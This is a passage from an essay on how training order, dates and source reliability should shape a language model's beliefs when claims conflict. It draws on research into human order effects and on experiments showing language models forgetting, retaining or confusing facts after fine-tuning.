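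The size of the disagreement between text and memory doesn't show which is right. A method called AdaCAD gives the text more weight the more the text changes the model's predictions. Pham Van and Tran tested it with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the text was wrong, the average weight was 0.375 if the model's own answer was right and 0.367 if that answer was also wrong, so the weight carried almost no information about which to trust. When the model knew the answer and the text was wrong, the model answered wrongly about 70 per cent of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20 per cent without it.

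Their own system first prompts the model for what it knows and estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the user supplies the prior. In their benchmark, GRACE, the model answers the same questions with correct, missing, wrong or conflicting information in the prompt. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Llama, the system scored 35.0 and the best competing method 27.5. With a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the scores were 45.3 and 29.4. When the user set the prior to the true share of correct texts, the system was up to 26 points better than the best fixed method and never significantly worse.

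The system did less well elsewhere. On ClashEval, a benchmark in which 89 per cent of the documents contain alterations, the version with Llama was far too confident, giving an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18 per cent of the time. A method that ignored the documents and often declined to answer scored higher. A good prior also doesn't help much if neither source has the answer. On a set of legal questions that the models mostly couldn't answer from memory, the version with Qwen scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the model without the system.

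These experiments concern texts in a prompt, which a system can compare with the model's memory before answering. After fine-tuning, both claims have affected the same weights, and the earlier one may no longer be available for comparison. A developer would probably have to apply any prior when choosing the training data.

### Missing dates and unknown rates of change

Many training texts have no date, and few contain enough information to judge their reliability, so training order may be the best clue available. Suppose that, when texts conflict, a developer's later batch contains the more recent claim 80 per cent of the time. With the figures used above, the credence in Lind should be 0.76 if the text naming him is the more recent one and 0.24 if it is the older one. If that text is in the later batch and an agent doesn't know the dates, its credence should be 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.24, or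 about 0.66. If the batches came in random order, the credence would be 0.5. Training order therefore matters only as far as it indicates the dates, and a model could use it only if it had information about which text came later in training.

Someone also has to estimate how fast facts change. In the earlier table, changing this estimate alone moved the credence in Lind from 0.50 to 0.90. A single rate won't work for every kind of fact, because an institute may change its head every five years, its address every fifty and its opening hours every summer.

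An agent can sometimes learn the rate of change from experience. *Hierarchical inference interactions in dynamic environments* (Kilpatrick, Eissa and colleagues, 2019) describes an ideal observer that estimates the current state of its surroundings and their rate of change together. But this requires repeated observations, and a model may have seen only three pages about the Harwick Institute. The developer could use the average rate for similar institutes instead, but would then have to decide which institutes are similar.

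Training order can also affect what an agent believes through its estimates of reliability. An agent without an oracle might judge a new source by whether it agrees with what the agent already believes. It would then put less trust in whichever source it read second, the one naming Okafor or the one naming Lind. To avoid this, the agent has to assess all the sources together, as Konieczny and colleagues do when they sort the whole list of messages again. For a language model, the developer would have to keep that list.

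### Whether the other three views survive as special cases

The view that order should make no difference is entirely right when the facts can't have changed. When claims have dates, it is also right about the order in which the model reads them. It is very close to the view in this section, since its supporters can also count dates as evidence. The two views differ mainly over undated texts, where training order may be evidence of a date.

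The claim with the latest date should win, wherever it appears in training, if facts change often enough or if each new source is much more reliable than the earlier ones. In the two-valued example, a 50 per cent chance of change means the older report provides no evidence about the present.

A model should keep an earlier belief when it has strong independent support and the fact rarely changes. If five independent sources, each right 90 per cent of the time, named Okafor in the past, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the answer has changed since then, one equally reliable report naming Lind raises the probability that Lind is now the right answer to only about 0.08.

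Clemente and colleagues found damage to unrelated facts, which is one argument for protecting earlier beliefs. This argument doesn't depend on dates or reliability. It bears on how, and perhaps whether, a developer should change the model, but not on which claim is true.

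## Order effects in human judgment, and whether they are errors

People often reach different beliefs when they receive the same information in a different order. The first items have the most influence in a primacy effect, and the last items have the most in a recency effect. Both are errors if order should make no difference. But a later report deserves more weight when the fact may have changed since the earlier one, so a recency effect could also be sensible. If good human reasoners are right to let order affect their beliefs, it would be odd to require that a language model's beliefs not depend on training order.

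### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, tried to explain both effects with one model. A person treats their current belief as an anchor and adjusts it for each new item:

*Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]*

*Sₖ* is the belief after *k* items, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *s(xₖ)* is how strong the person judges the latest item to be. *R* is the value that strength is compared with, and *wₖ* is the weight of the adjustment. People can encode an item in two ways. In evaluation, they treat it as evidence for or against the claim, so its strength runs from −1 to 1 and *R* is 0. In estimation, they treat it as suggesting a position between 0 and 1. *R* is then the current belief, which moves part of the way towards the suggested position, much as in the averaging rule that favours later sources.

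The weight depends on the current belief:

*wₖ = α × Sₖ₋₁ if the item is negative*

*wₖ = β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) if the item is positive*

Here α and β, both between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. The stronger the belief, the more a negative item lowers it and the less a positive item raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

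Suppose someone's belief that Lind heads the Harwick Institute is 0.5. They read a newsletter that supports this claim, with a strength of 0.4, and a web page that counts against it, with a strength of −0.4. Let α and β both be 1.

| Order | Belief after the first item | Belief after the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter, then web page | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Web page, then newsletter | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

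The last item has more influence in both cases. The gap of 0.16 equals α × β × 0.4 × 0.4 and would be the same for any starting belief. It arises because a negative item removes a fixed share of the belief, while a positive item removes a fixed share of the doubt, so the result depends on which comes first. Order makes no difference when both items are positive. If the newsletter has a strength of 0.4 and a second newsletter has a strength of 0.2, the belief ends at 0.76 in either order.

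So far, the model predicts only recency. It can also predict primacy because people do not always adjust their beliefs after each item. For conflicting evidence, Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions depend on the task:

| Task | People answer after each item | People answer only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series of simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series of complex items | Recency | Recency |
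| Long series | A shift towards primacy | A shift towards primacy |

When people answer only at the end and the items are simple, they anchor on the first item and adjust once for all the others. If the items are too complex to hold in mind, people adjust after each one, even if nobody asks for an answer. In a long series they grow tired, so α and β fall and later items have less effect.

### How the predictions have fared

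Early tests supported the prediction of recency. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) found the effect in auditors, who revise their view of a company's accounts as evidence comes in. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when the items of evidence conflicted, and the effect was stronger when their values were further apart, as the formula implies. The effect persisted after participants received training to help them understand the task.

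The model is harder to test when people can choose how they form their judgments. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* studies a risky task where people inflate a balloon step by step. It points out that participants could have used both evaluation and estimation, and switched between adjusting at each step and judging a whole series. These choices can lead to different order effects, so the model can be made to fit many results after the fact.

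Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, ran a stricter test. Participants judged which of two states was true, giving a probability after each of four independent signals. Each signal pointed to the true state 60 per cent of the time in one version and 80 per cent in another. If both states are equally likely at first, and three signals favour one state and one favours the other, Bayes' rule gives the favoured state a probability of 0.69 in the first version and 0.94 in the second, regardless of when the conflicting signal appears.

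For a quarter to a third of participants, final belief in the favoured state was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier. Some of these participants concluded that the other state was more likely, although three of the four signals were against it. The other participants showed no order effect in almost all cases.

The belief-adjustment model fits the smaller group better than the larger one. With the settings from the Harwick example, it gives a final belief of 0.54 if the conflicting signal comes fourth, 0.70 if it comes third and 0.79 if it comes second. Sarnoff found almost no gap between the second and third positions, even in the group that overreacted. Stronger adjustments for positive evidence would narrow this gap in the model. But no setting can reproduce the majority's behaviour, because the order effect is proportional to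 α × β. It disappears only for people who ignore all the positive or all the negative evidence, and the majority responded to both.

Sarnoff also found evidence against the model's assumption that the current belief, or anchor, is all a person carries forward from earlier items. Sarnoff compared each update in a sequence with a separate task, in which the experimenter gave the same person the same starting probability and then showed them the same signal. People who showed no order effects ended with more extreme beliefs in the sequence than in the separate task, by as much as 15 percentage points. They seem to have considered the whole set of signals instead of only adjusting their last answer. A person can therefore avoid order effects and still depart from Bayes' rule.

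### Primacy and the influence of retracted claims

Cameron Peterson and Wesley DuCharme reported a classic case of primacy in *A Primacy Effect in Subjective Probability Revision* (1967). Participants watched the experimenters draw coloured chips and judged which of two urns the chips came from. The experimenters had arranged the draws so that the first 30 favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other equally strongly. After 60 draws, the two urns should have seemed equally likely again, but participants still leaned towards the one the early chips had favoured.

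Hogarth and Einhorn predict a shift towards primacy in long series like this one, but one experiment is not enough to establish that tiredness was the cause. Participants may instead have formed a firm opinion that influenced how they interpreted the later chips. However, DuCharme did not find primacy in another experiment in 1970, and other researchers have found recency in similar tasks.

In the continued influence effect, people keep relying on a claim after it has been explicitly withdrawn. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. One message reported that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A correction stating that the closet had been empty came immediately afterwards for some participants and later in the story for others. When participants then explained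 features of the fire, they still drew on the paint and gas, even when they could recall the correction. Those who received the correction immediately made as many of these inferences as those who received it late, so the effect does not depend on having time to build other beliefs on the false claim.

Johnson and Seifert found that participants relied less on the retracted claim when the story gave another cause of the fire. A correction that only removes a cause leaves a gap in the story, which people may fill with the explanation they already know. Similarly, a language model could learn to say that Lind heads the institute but still answer yes when asked whether Okafor does.

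*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. False claims still influenced people after being corrected, but the effect was small on average, with a correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well when the false claim had come from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when time had passed before the correction.

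Some of this would be reasonable even for someone who applied Bayes' rule perfectly. In the example of the forged newsletter, learning for certain that it was a forgery lowered the credence in Lind from 0.95 back to 0.5. Suppose instead that the report of a forgery comes from a source that is right 90 per cent of the time. The newsletter is then equally likely to be genuine or forged, because the source's reliability offsets the newsletter's initial 0.9 chance of being genuine. The credence in Lind should be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. The newsletter raised the credence by 0.45, and 0.25 of that, more than half, should remain after the retraction.

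Saoirse Connor Desai, Toby Pilditch and Jens Madsen make a similar case in *The Rational Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020). Their argument explains why the credibility of the original source matters, but it is a less convincing explanation of people who fully accept that the closet was empty and then mention the paint anyway. These people seem to reason from a claim they would deny if asked directly.

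### Rational explanations of order effects

Angela Yu and Jonathan Cohen (2008) defended a different kind of order effect in *Sequential Effects: Superstition or Rational Behavior?* In the experiments they modelled, people press one of two keys depending on which of two stimuli appears. The stimuli come in random order, yet people respond faster when the latest one continues a run of repetitions or alternations, as if the last few trials helped to predict the next.

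Yu and Cohen compared two learners that use Bayes' rule. One assumes that the probability of a repetition is fixed. After hundreds of trials, it has so much evidence that a short run hardly changes its prediction, so its order effects fade. The other assumes that the probability may change at any trial, and its order effects persist, as they do in people. If the probability has a 0.8 chance of staying the same from one trial to the next, it has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, chance of staying the same for ten trials, so evidence from ten trials ago should get little weight.

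This makes the behaviour reasonable for somebody who does not know that the sequence is random, even though the assumption of change is wrong in the experiment. Yu and Cohen also showed that a learner can get close to the full calculation by giving each observation a little less weight than the one after it, so it can behave in nearly the same way without reasoning about change.

People who assume that the world changes should favour recent evidence, so this assumption does not easily explain primacy. *Semi-rational Models of Conditioning* (Daw, Courville and Dayan, 2008) addresses this problem and discusses an effect called highlighting. Suppose people first learn that a fever with a rash indicates one disease, and later that a fever with a cough indicates another. They then tend to choose the first disease for a patient with only a fever, but the second for a patient with a rash and a cough.

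Daw and colleagues suggest that people use Bayes' rule approximately because the exact calculation needs too much memory. An exact learner would keep a probability for every possible combination of links between symptoms and diseases. A learner with less memory might keep only a few promising combinations, or a simplified summary of them, and what it discards depends on what it has seen so far. If it drops the right hypothesis early, later evidence may not restore it. Order then affects the result even if the learner believes the world is stable.

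Such shortcuts may be the best that a limited mind can do, but the resulting belief can still be wrong. If two doctors diagnose a patient differently because they studied the same training cases in a different order, their limited memory explains the disagreement but is not a reason to believe either diagnosis. Limited memory can, however, justify giving somewhat more weight to recent evidence, because a person who only vaguely remembers how confident they were yesterday should rely on that memory less than someone who remembers it exactly.

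### Habit or adaptation

A learner that adapts to change should rely more on recent evidence where facts change often and less where they are stable. It should also use recent evidence to predict tomorrow but all the evidence to describe an average. A habit of favoring recent evidence would have much the same effect in every setting and on every question.

People adapt to some extent to how often the state changes. The participants tested by Glaze and colleagues discounted old evidence more when changes were more frequent, though they tended to overestimate low rates of change and underestimate high ones. In Sarnoff's study the state could not change, and most participants were appropriately unaffected by order. The minority overreacted to a conflicting signal and corrected themselves as soon as another signal followed. This doesn't fit an assumption that the state might change, which should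 reduce the weight of old signals gradually.

Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, tested whether the recency effect depends on the question asked. They showed 186 people 24 imaginary days. On each day, the participant either took a medicine or did not, and either had a side effect or did not. For half the participants, the medicine had no effect on the first 12 days and a strong effect on the last 12. The others saw the reverse. Everyone did the task twice, once with the days about 15 seconds apart and once on their phones, with one imaginary day per real day.

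In the quick version, none of the five summary judgments showed a significant order effect. In the slow version, which ran over 24 real days, four of the five showed recency, with the two groups differing by about a third to half of a standard deviation. Neither version showed primacy, although 24 items is a long series by the standards of the belief-adjustment model. The direct comparisons between the two versions were not significant, so it is uncertain whether spreading out the evidence increases recency.

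The pattern across questions counts against deliberate adaptation. Recency would have been most useful for predicting the side effect on the next day, but that was the only judgment where it was not significant. The effect was largest when participants judged the average strength over all 24 days, which called for weighting each day equally. They also showed recency when estimating how often each combination of medicine and side effect had occurred. They had noticed the change, so ignorance of it can't explain why they gave too much weight to recent days.

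Better memory for the last days doesn't seem to explain it either. In the slow version, participants recalled the details of the last day no better than those of the middle days. They may have updated a running impression a little each day, without keeping a record of the individual days. Updating this way would often work well in a changing world, but in this experiment it gave a biased answer to a question about the past. Order effects in people are therefore sometimes appropriate and sometimes not, and people may not be able to turn them off when the question changes.

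### Conflicting values within one prompt

Psychologists also study interference, in which learning one thing makes it harder to remember another. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) adapted a test of interference for 39 language models. Each prompt gave an initial value for 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism", and then repeatedly replaced the values, with the categories mixed together. The model then had to give either the first or the latest value of a category. Both questions used the same kind of list, so only the position of the right answer differed.

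With three values per category, the models answered about 94 per cent of questions correctly, both for the first value and for the latest. With 300, they gave the first value correctly 25 per cent of the time and the latest only 3 per cent. All 39 models did better on first values than on latest values over the whole range. Chattaraj and Raj contrast this with similar tests on people, in which new associations usually disrupt old ones more than old ones disrupt new ones.

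The models therefore give earlier values instead of the latest one, but not always the first. Other values from the same category made up 56 per cent of their errors. With three values per category, these mostly came from near the start of the list, but with longer lists they came from closer to the middle on average. In most of the other errors, the model gave no value.

The imbalance varied widely between models. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest values, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. Larger models were better at recalling first values, but size did not significantly predict how well they recalled the latest ones. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early text has an advantage because each token in these networks can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. They did not test this explanation by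 examining the networks' internal workings.

These results concern order within a prompt, and Chattaraj and Raj explicitly distinguish them from forgetting during training. While a model reads a prompt, its weights stay the same and it can still use all the earlier text. The proposed advantage for early text depends on this, and a model answering a question cannot look back at its training texts in the same way. The test questions are also about which value came first or last, and a model can answer them without believing any of the values. If a model learned about Okafor in pretraining and about Lind in fine-tuning, a question about the institute's head contains neither name, so the prompt has no earlier or later item to favour.

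## Whether later training replaces the earlier belief

A single number is enough to show why training depends on order. Let it be a model's confidence that Okafor heads the Harwick Institute, and let it start at 0. Each training text has a target, which is 1 if the text names Okafor and 0 if it names Lind. Each step moves the number a tenth of the way to the target:

*new value = old value + 0.1 × (target − old value)*

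Fifty texts naming Okafor raise the number to 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.99. Ten texts naming Lind then multiply it by 0.9 ten times, which leaves about 0.35. If the ten texts about Lind come first, they leave the number at 0, where it started, and the fifty about Okafor then raise it to about 0.99. Both orders use the same texts, whose targets average 50/60, or about 0.83.

| Size of each step | Fifty texts on Okafor, then ten on Lind | Ten texts on Lind, then fifty on Okafor |
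|---|---|---|
| Always 1/10 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 1/*t* at step *t* | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1/10 for fifty steps, then 1/1,000 for ten | 0.98 | 0.99 |

With a constant step of 0.1, a text that comes *k* steps before the end has a weight of 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ in the final value. The last text has a weight of 0.1, a text ten steps earlier 0.035, and a text fifty steps earlier only 0.0005. Steps of 1/*t* weight every text equally, because they keep the number equal to the average of the targets so far. But after a million texts, one more can move the number by only a millionth, so the learner would hardly respond if the institute appointed a new head.

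A constant step, like the shortcut that Yu and Cohen described, therefore suits a changing world, while shrinking steps suit a fixed one. However, a constant step discounts texts by their place in training rather than by their date, so if the newsletters from 2009 arrive last, the model treats them as the most recent news. It also applies the same discount to facts that change, such as who heads an institute, and facts that don't, such as the boiling point of water.

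### How far real training resembles the single number

AdamW, the most widely used algorithm for pretraining language models, moves the weights a little at each step and also shrinks them slightly towards zero, which is called weight decay. According to *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024), the weights are therefore a moving average of past updates, in which recent updates count for more. The average reaches back roughly 1/(*ηλ*) steps, where the learning rate *η* controls the size of each step and *λ* is the strength of the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, this is about 33,000 steps.

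A short fine-tuning run changes a model's answer because each gradient step depends on the model's current error, as in the formula above. While the model gives "Lind" too low a probability, each text that names him raises that probability and lowers the probability of other names, including "Okafor". Weight decay is too weak to explain the change, since a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with the same weight decay, shrink the old weights by only 0.1%.

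Developers also vary the size of the training steps, usually by lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured how well finished models predicted each batch of their training data. All the batches came from the same shuffled mixture, so on average only their position in training could affect the result. The models did not always predict the last batches best. In one run, the learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70 per cent of the steps, and the finished model did best on batches from before the fall.

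The last row of the table shows a similar effect, with ten texts about Lind barely changing the number once the steps are a hundred times smaller. Bergsma and co-authors confirmed that position matters in practice by training ten models, each given the same amount of code-heavy data in a different tenth of its training. The model that did best on code had received this data at the point where the earlier measurements showed the best retention.

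They also note that early updates lose some of their effect because the rest of the network keeps changing. So even in a single shuffled pretraining run, the final credence in Okafor can depend on where the pages about her appeared, which violates commutativity.

The single number leaves out much of what happens in a language model. A model uses the same weights for many questions, so training it on texts about Lind can also affect its answers about other institutes. It can name Lind when asked who the head is, but answer yes when asked whether Okafor is the head. It can also learn that Okafor was the head in 2025 and Lind in 2026, without treating the two claims as conflicting. And a network may retain traces of a belief it no longer states, whereas a number that has fallen from 0.99 to 0.35 doesn't show that it was ever higher.

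### Stating the new answer and confirming the old one

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested separately whether models state a fact and whether they confirm it. They invented 150 facts, such as that a medicine called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on these sentences. They then replaced the answer in every sentence with a new one and continued training.

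After the switch, the models almost always gave the new answer instead of the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Under the yes-or-no measure that Hofweber and colleagues propose, such a model's credences in Okafor and Lind could add up to far more than 1.

The training texts help to explain this. A sentence that names Lind lowers the probability of "Okafor" in the same position, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1. No such constraint links the answers to separate yes-or-no questions, so a model can answer yes for both Lind and Okafor. Davidson and colleagues point out that nothing in their training data stated that the old facts were false. To reject Okafor, a model would have to infer that she can't be the head if Lind is, and fine-tuned models often fail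 to make such inferences from what they have learned. The same problem is likely in practice, since news reports about a new head rarely say that older pages are out of date.

A model that confirms both the earlier and the later answer is clearly mistaken if only one can be true, as with a post that only one person can hold. But a disease can have two cures, so a model that accepts both may have learned a second fact without any reason to give up the first.

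Models also learned to confirm facts before they could state them. When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models soon lost much of their ability to state the invented ones, but their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. The larger models kept more of it.

OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When given scores to check, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones.

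But a model can also say yes because it has a general tendency to agree. Across stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, GPT 5.4 accepted 82 per cent of true statements and rejected only 64 per cent of false ones. When it reasoned for longer, the figures were 90 and 61 per cent, so it agreed more often with both kinds of statement. To test whether a model still believes in Okafor, an experimenter should therefore also ask about a name that never appeared in training.

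Davidson and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song had held a certain position in a given week. Some of the incorrect songs they asked about were chosen at random from that week's top ten. Others had held the same position one, three or five weeks earlier or later. Only one song can hold a position in a given week, so the possible answers are mutually exclusive.

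Both models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song. The odds of a correct rejection were about 40 per cent lower, after adjusting for the year and the number of weeks between the two songs. The difference was greatest for songs from the week before or after and had faded by five weeks.

It is less clear that this shows an old belief surviving an update. The models may have confused neighbouring dates, since every song in the comparison had held the position at some time. If the models had failed to replace old answers, songs from earlier weeks should mislead them more than songs from later weeks. This was true of GPT 5.4, but earlier and later songs misled Gemini 3 Flash about equally. Also, no one outside the two companies knows the order in which the models were trained on the charts.

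Models also sometimes keep giving outdated answers. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), a small model still gave the old answer to about a tenth of reworded questions on one test set after a single update. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) found outdated advice in models' answers about medical guidance that had changed. The outdated content remained in 10.7 per cent of answers when a revision had altered the strength or certainty of a recommendation, and in 3.0 per cent when the revision had added something. Training order need not be the cause, because older advice may also appear in more documents.

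Later training can also remove claims that a model should keep. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes further pretraining of an open model on facts whose answers had changed between 2001 and 2023, such as who coaches a team. For some of these facts, the training data also repeated the historical answers. For the rest, the model lost about a quarter of the answers about past years that it had originally given correctly. Its answers about facts from another test set did not get worse. If Lind succeeded Okafor, this kind of loss would leave the model right about the current head but wrong about the previous one.

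### Forgetting facts that nothing contradicted

A model may stop naming Okafor even if no later text mentions the Harwick Institute. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues studied this kind of forgetting by teaching a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one at a time (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, 2026). One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts conflicted with ordinary knowledge, but they did not contradict one another.

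In one condition, O'Neill and co-authors trained the model repeatedly on the same statement in two formats. In another, they used 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences. They then tested the first nineteen facts with new questions. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to apply it, such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

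After training on all twenty facts, the model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly if it had seen each fact as a repeated statement, and 46 per cent if it had seen each fact with varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 3 and 37 per cent. Three other methods, which trained the model to imitate a copy of itself that had the fact in its prompt, gave scores between 13 and 31 per cent.

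O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, varying the training method at each stage to find out which stage's method mattered more. This table gives the share of questions about the first fact that the model answered correctly after both stages.

| How the model learned the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
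| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the training for the later facts made a difference of almost 38 percentage points, while changing it for the first fact had no clear effect. In this experiment, then, whether the model could still use a fact depended mainly on how the developer taught it unrelated things afterwards. On the view that earlier beliefs deserve protection, a belief should instead survive because it has strong support or because much else depends on it. However, the varied examples were not independent evidence, so the experiment does not show whether a fact from hundreds of separate sources would have lasted better.

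Variety itself may not be the cause, because training on one repeated sentence also changed the weights more than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. The twenty rounds of training also did some general damage. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on unrelated tests fell from 81 to 62 per cent.

The model kept some trace of the facts it could no longer use. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which it had learned a fact from repeated statements and later failed every question about it. In the median case, the statement of the fact kept 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned the fact. If training had made a statement 1,000 times as probable, keeping 69 per cent of the gain in log-probability would leave it about 117 times as probable as before training. By coincidence, about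 69 per cent of the model's wrong answers in these cases also contained material from facts it had learned later.

This suggests that later facts interfered with earlier ones that the network still partly stored. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the forgotten facts were recoverable. A model may also give a high probability to a sentence without being able to use the information in it. For example, it could do so for a sentence about Zorvathine's melting point and still choose the metal for a container that has to stay cold.

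Other evidence confirms that new facts can displace even unrelated old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new facts. When the experimenters left the new facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed stable, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

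Training on contradictory facts may make the damage worse, as it seemed to in the experiments by Clemente and colleagues. In GPT-2 XL, unrelated knowledge degraded even when the model failed to learn the contradictory facts. A developer who tries to replace Okafor with Lind could therefore damage the model's other beliefs and still fail to make the replacement.

### Forgotten facts that can return

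Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, studied spurious forgetting, in which a network stops giving an answer that it still stores. They pretrained a small language model on facts about 4,000 fictional people, including their hometowns and employers. They divided the possible answers to each question into two groups. Half of the people had answers from the first group and half from the second. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group.

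The model's recall of the facts with first-group answers soon fell to 12 per cent. It then partly recovered, although the training data included none of these facts, and later declined again more slowly. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer above all other first-group answers for 86 per cent of the facts. It had mostly kept the differences between the old facts, but it now preferred second-group answers for every person.

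A simpler mathematical model shows how this can happen. A network represents each fact internally as a list of numbers, and facts of the same kind have similar representations. If *α* measures how much the inputs for any two facts overlap, training on new facts initially moves every old fact by about the same amount:

*rate of change of an old fact's representation ≈ −α × average error on the new facts*

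If the new answers are spread over both groups, the errors largely cancel out. If all the new answers come from one group, the errors point in the same direction and all the old facts move towards that group. This shared movement is fast because, with 128 new facts and an overlap of 0.5, the average error affects every fact with a weight of 0.5, while each new fact's own error affects its representation with a weight of only 1/128. The network therefore learns what the new answers have in common long before it learns which person each answer belongs to.

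The recovery depends on a component of the network that keeps all representations at a fixed length. As the part of each representation that all facts share grows, it leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This does no harm while the network is still wrong about the new people individually. Once it has learned about them, the shared part interferes with the right answers, so further training shrinks it for new and old facts alike. Small changes to the representation of each old fact also accumulate, causing the slower loss that training does not reverse.

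Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, it answered correctly on 87 per cent of a set of real facts. They fine-tuned it on new facts about either invented people or little-known real products. The resulting change in each weight matrix was a combination of many patterns, or directions. They removed only the strongest direction, which typically made up about 15 per cent of the squared size of the change.

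| New facts | Steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts recalled after the removal | New facts recalled | New facts recalled after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

After 80 steps of training on the invented people, the model had learned almost nothing new but seemed to have forgotten two thirds of the old facts. Removing one direction brought most of them back, so the model still stored those facts but had lost access to them. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

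The removal also weakened the new facts, as the last column shows, but it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing models that recalled the same share of the new facts. For the real products, when that share was 34 per cent, the model recalled 88 per cent of the old facts after the removal, compared with 73 per cent at the matching point in ordinary training.

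Training alone reversed the collapse only for the invented people. Their names gave no clue to their answers, whereas a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer. Palit and colleagues think this clue kept the common shift useful for the products, so training never undid it.

None of the new facts contradicted the old ones, and Palit and colleagues deliberately kept the answers apart. The results apply most directly to a model that stops naming Okafor because it has just learned about hundreds of other institutes. If the new texts instead name Lind as head of the same institute, they change the answer to the same question. This is likely to cause more of the changes specific to one fact, which were the ones that lasted in these experiments. A true contradiction might therefore erase more of the old belief, but this needs a separate test.

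### Early training that makes later learning harder

Early training can also affect what a model learns later, even if the model no longer shows what it first learned. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, call this primacy bias. They first trained simple networks to match pictures with random labels, then mainly trained them on the correct labels. Small networks ended with lower accuracy than networks of the same size that had received the correct labels from the start. The difference almost disappeared in large enough networks.

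By the end of training, the networks had largely stopped giving the random labels. In the small networks, however, the early training had used many of the same units that they later needed for the correct labels. In larger networks, the two tasks shared fewer units. Harwani and Zheng suggest that small networks have trouble reusing units that early training has already shaped, though they did not establish exactly why.

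They then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and a billion weights. Some began with English text and others with computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half of training, all of them received three parts English to one part of the other material. At every size, the models that started with other material were worse at predicting English.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of order, because the models that started with English also received much more of it. At the largest size, they trained on English for about 75,000 steps, compared with about 32,000 for the others. The experiment with pictures is better evidence for a lasting effect of early training, because its second phase was four times as long as the first and continued until performance stopped improving.

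Mixing some of the later data into the early training reduced the problem. In their main test, Harwani and Zheng randomly replaced 30 per cent of the training steps with steps on a sample of the later English data, which lowered the final error on English without adding steps. This may help a developer who plans to add a new kind of material at the end of training.

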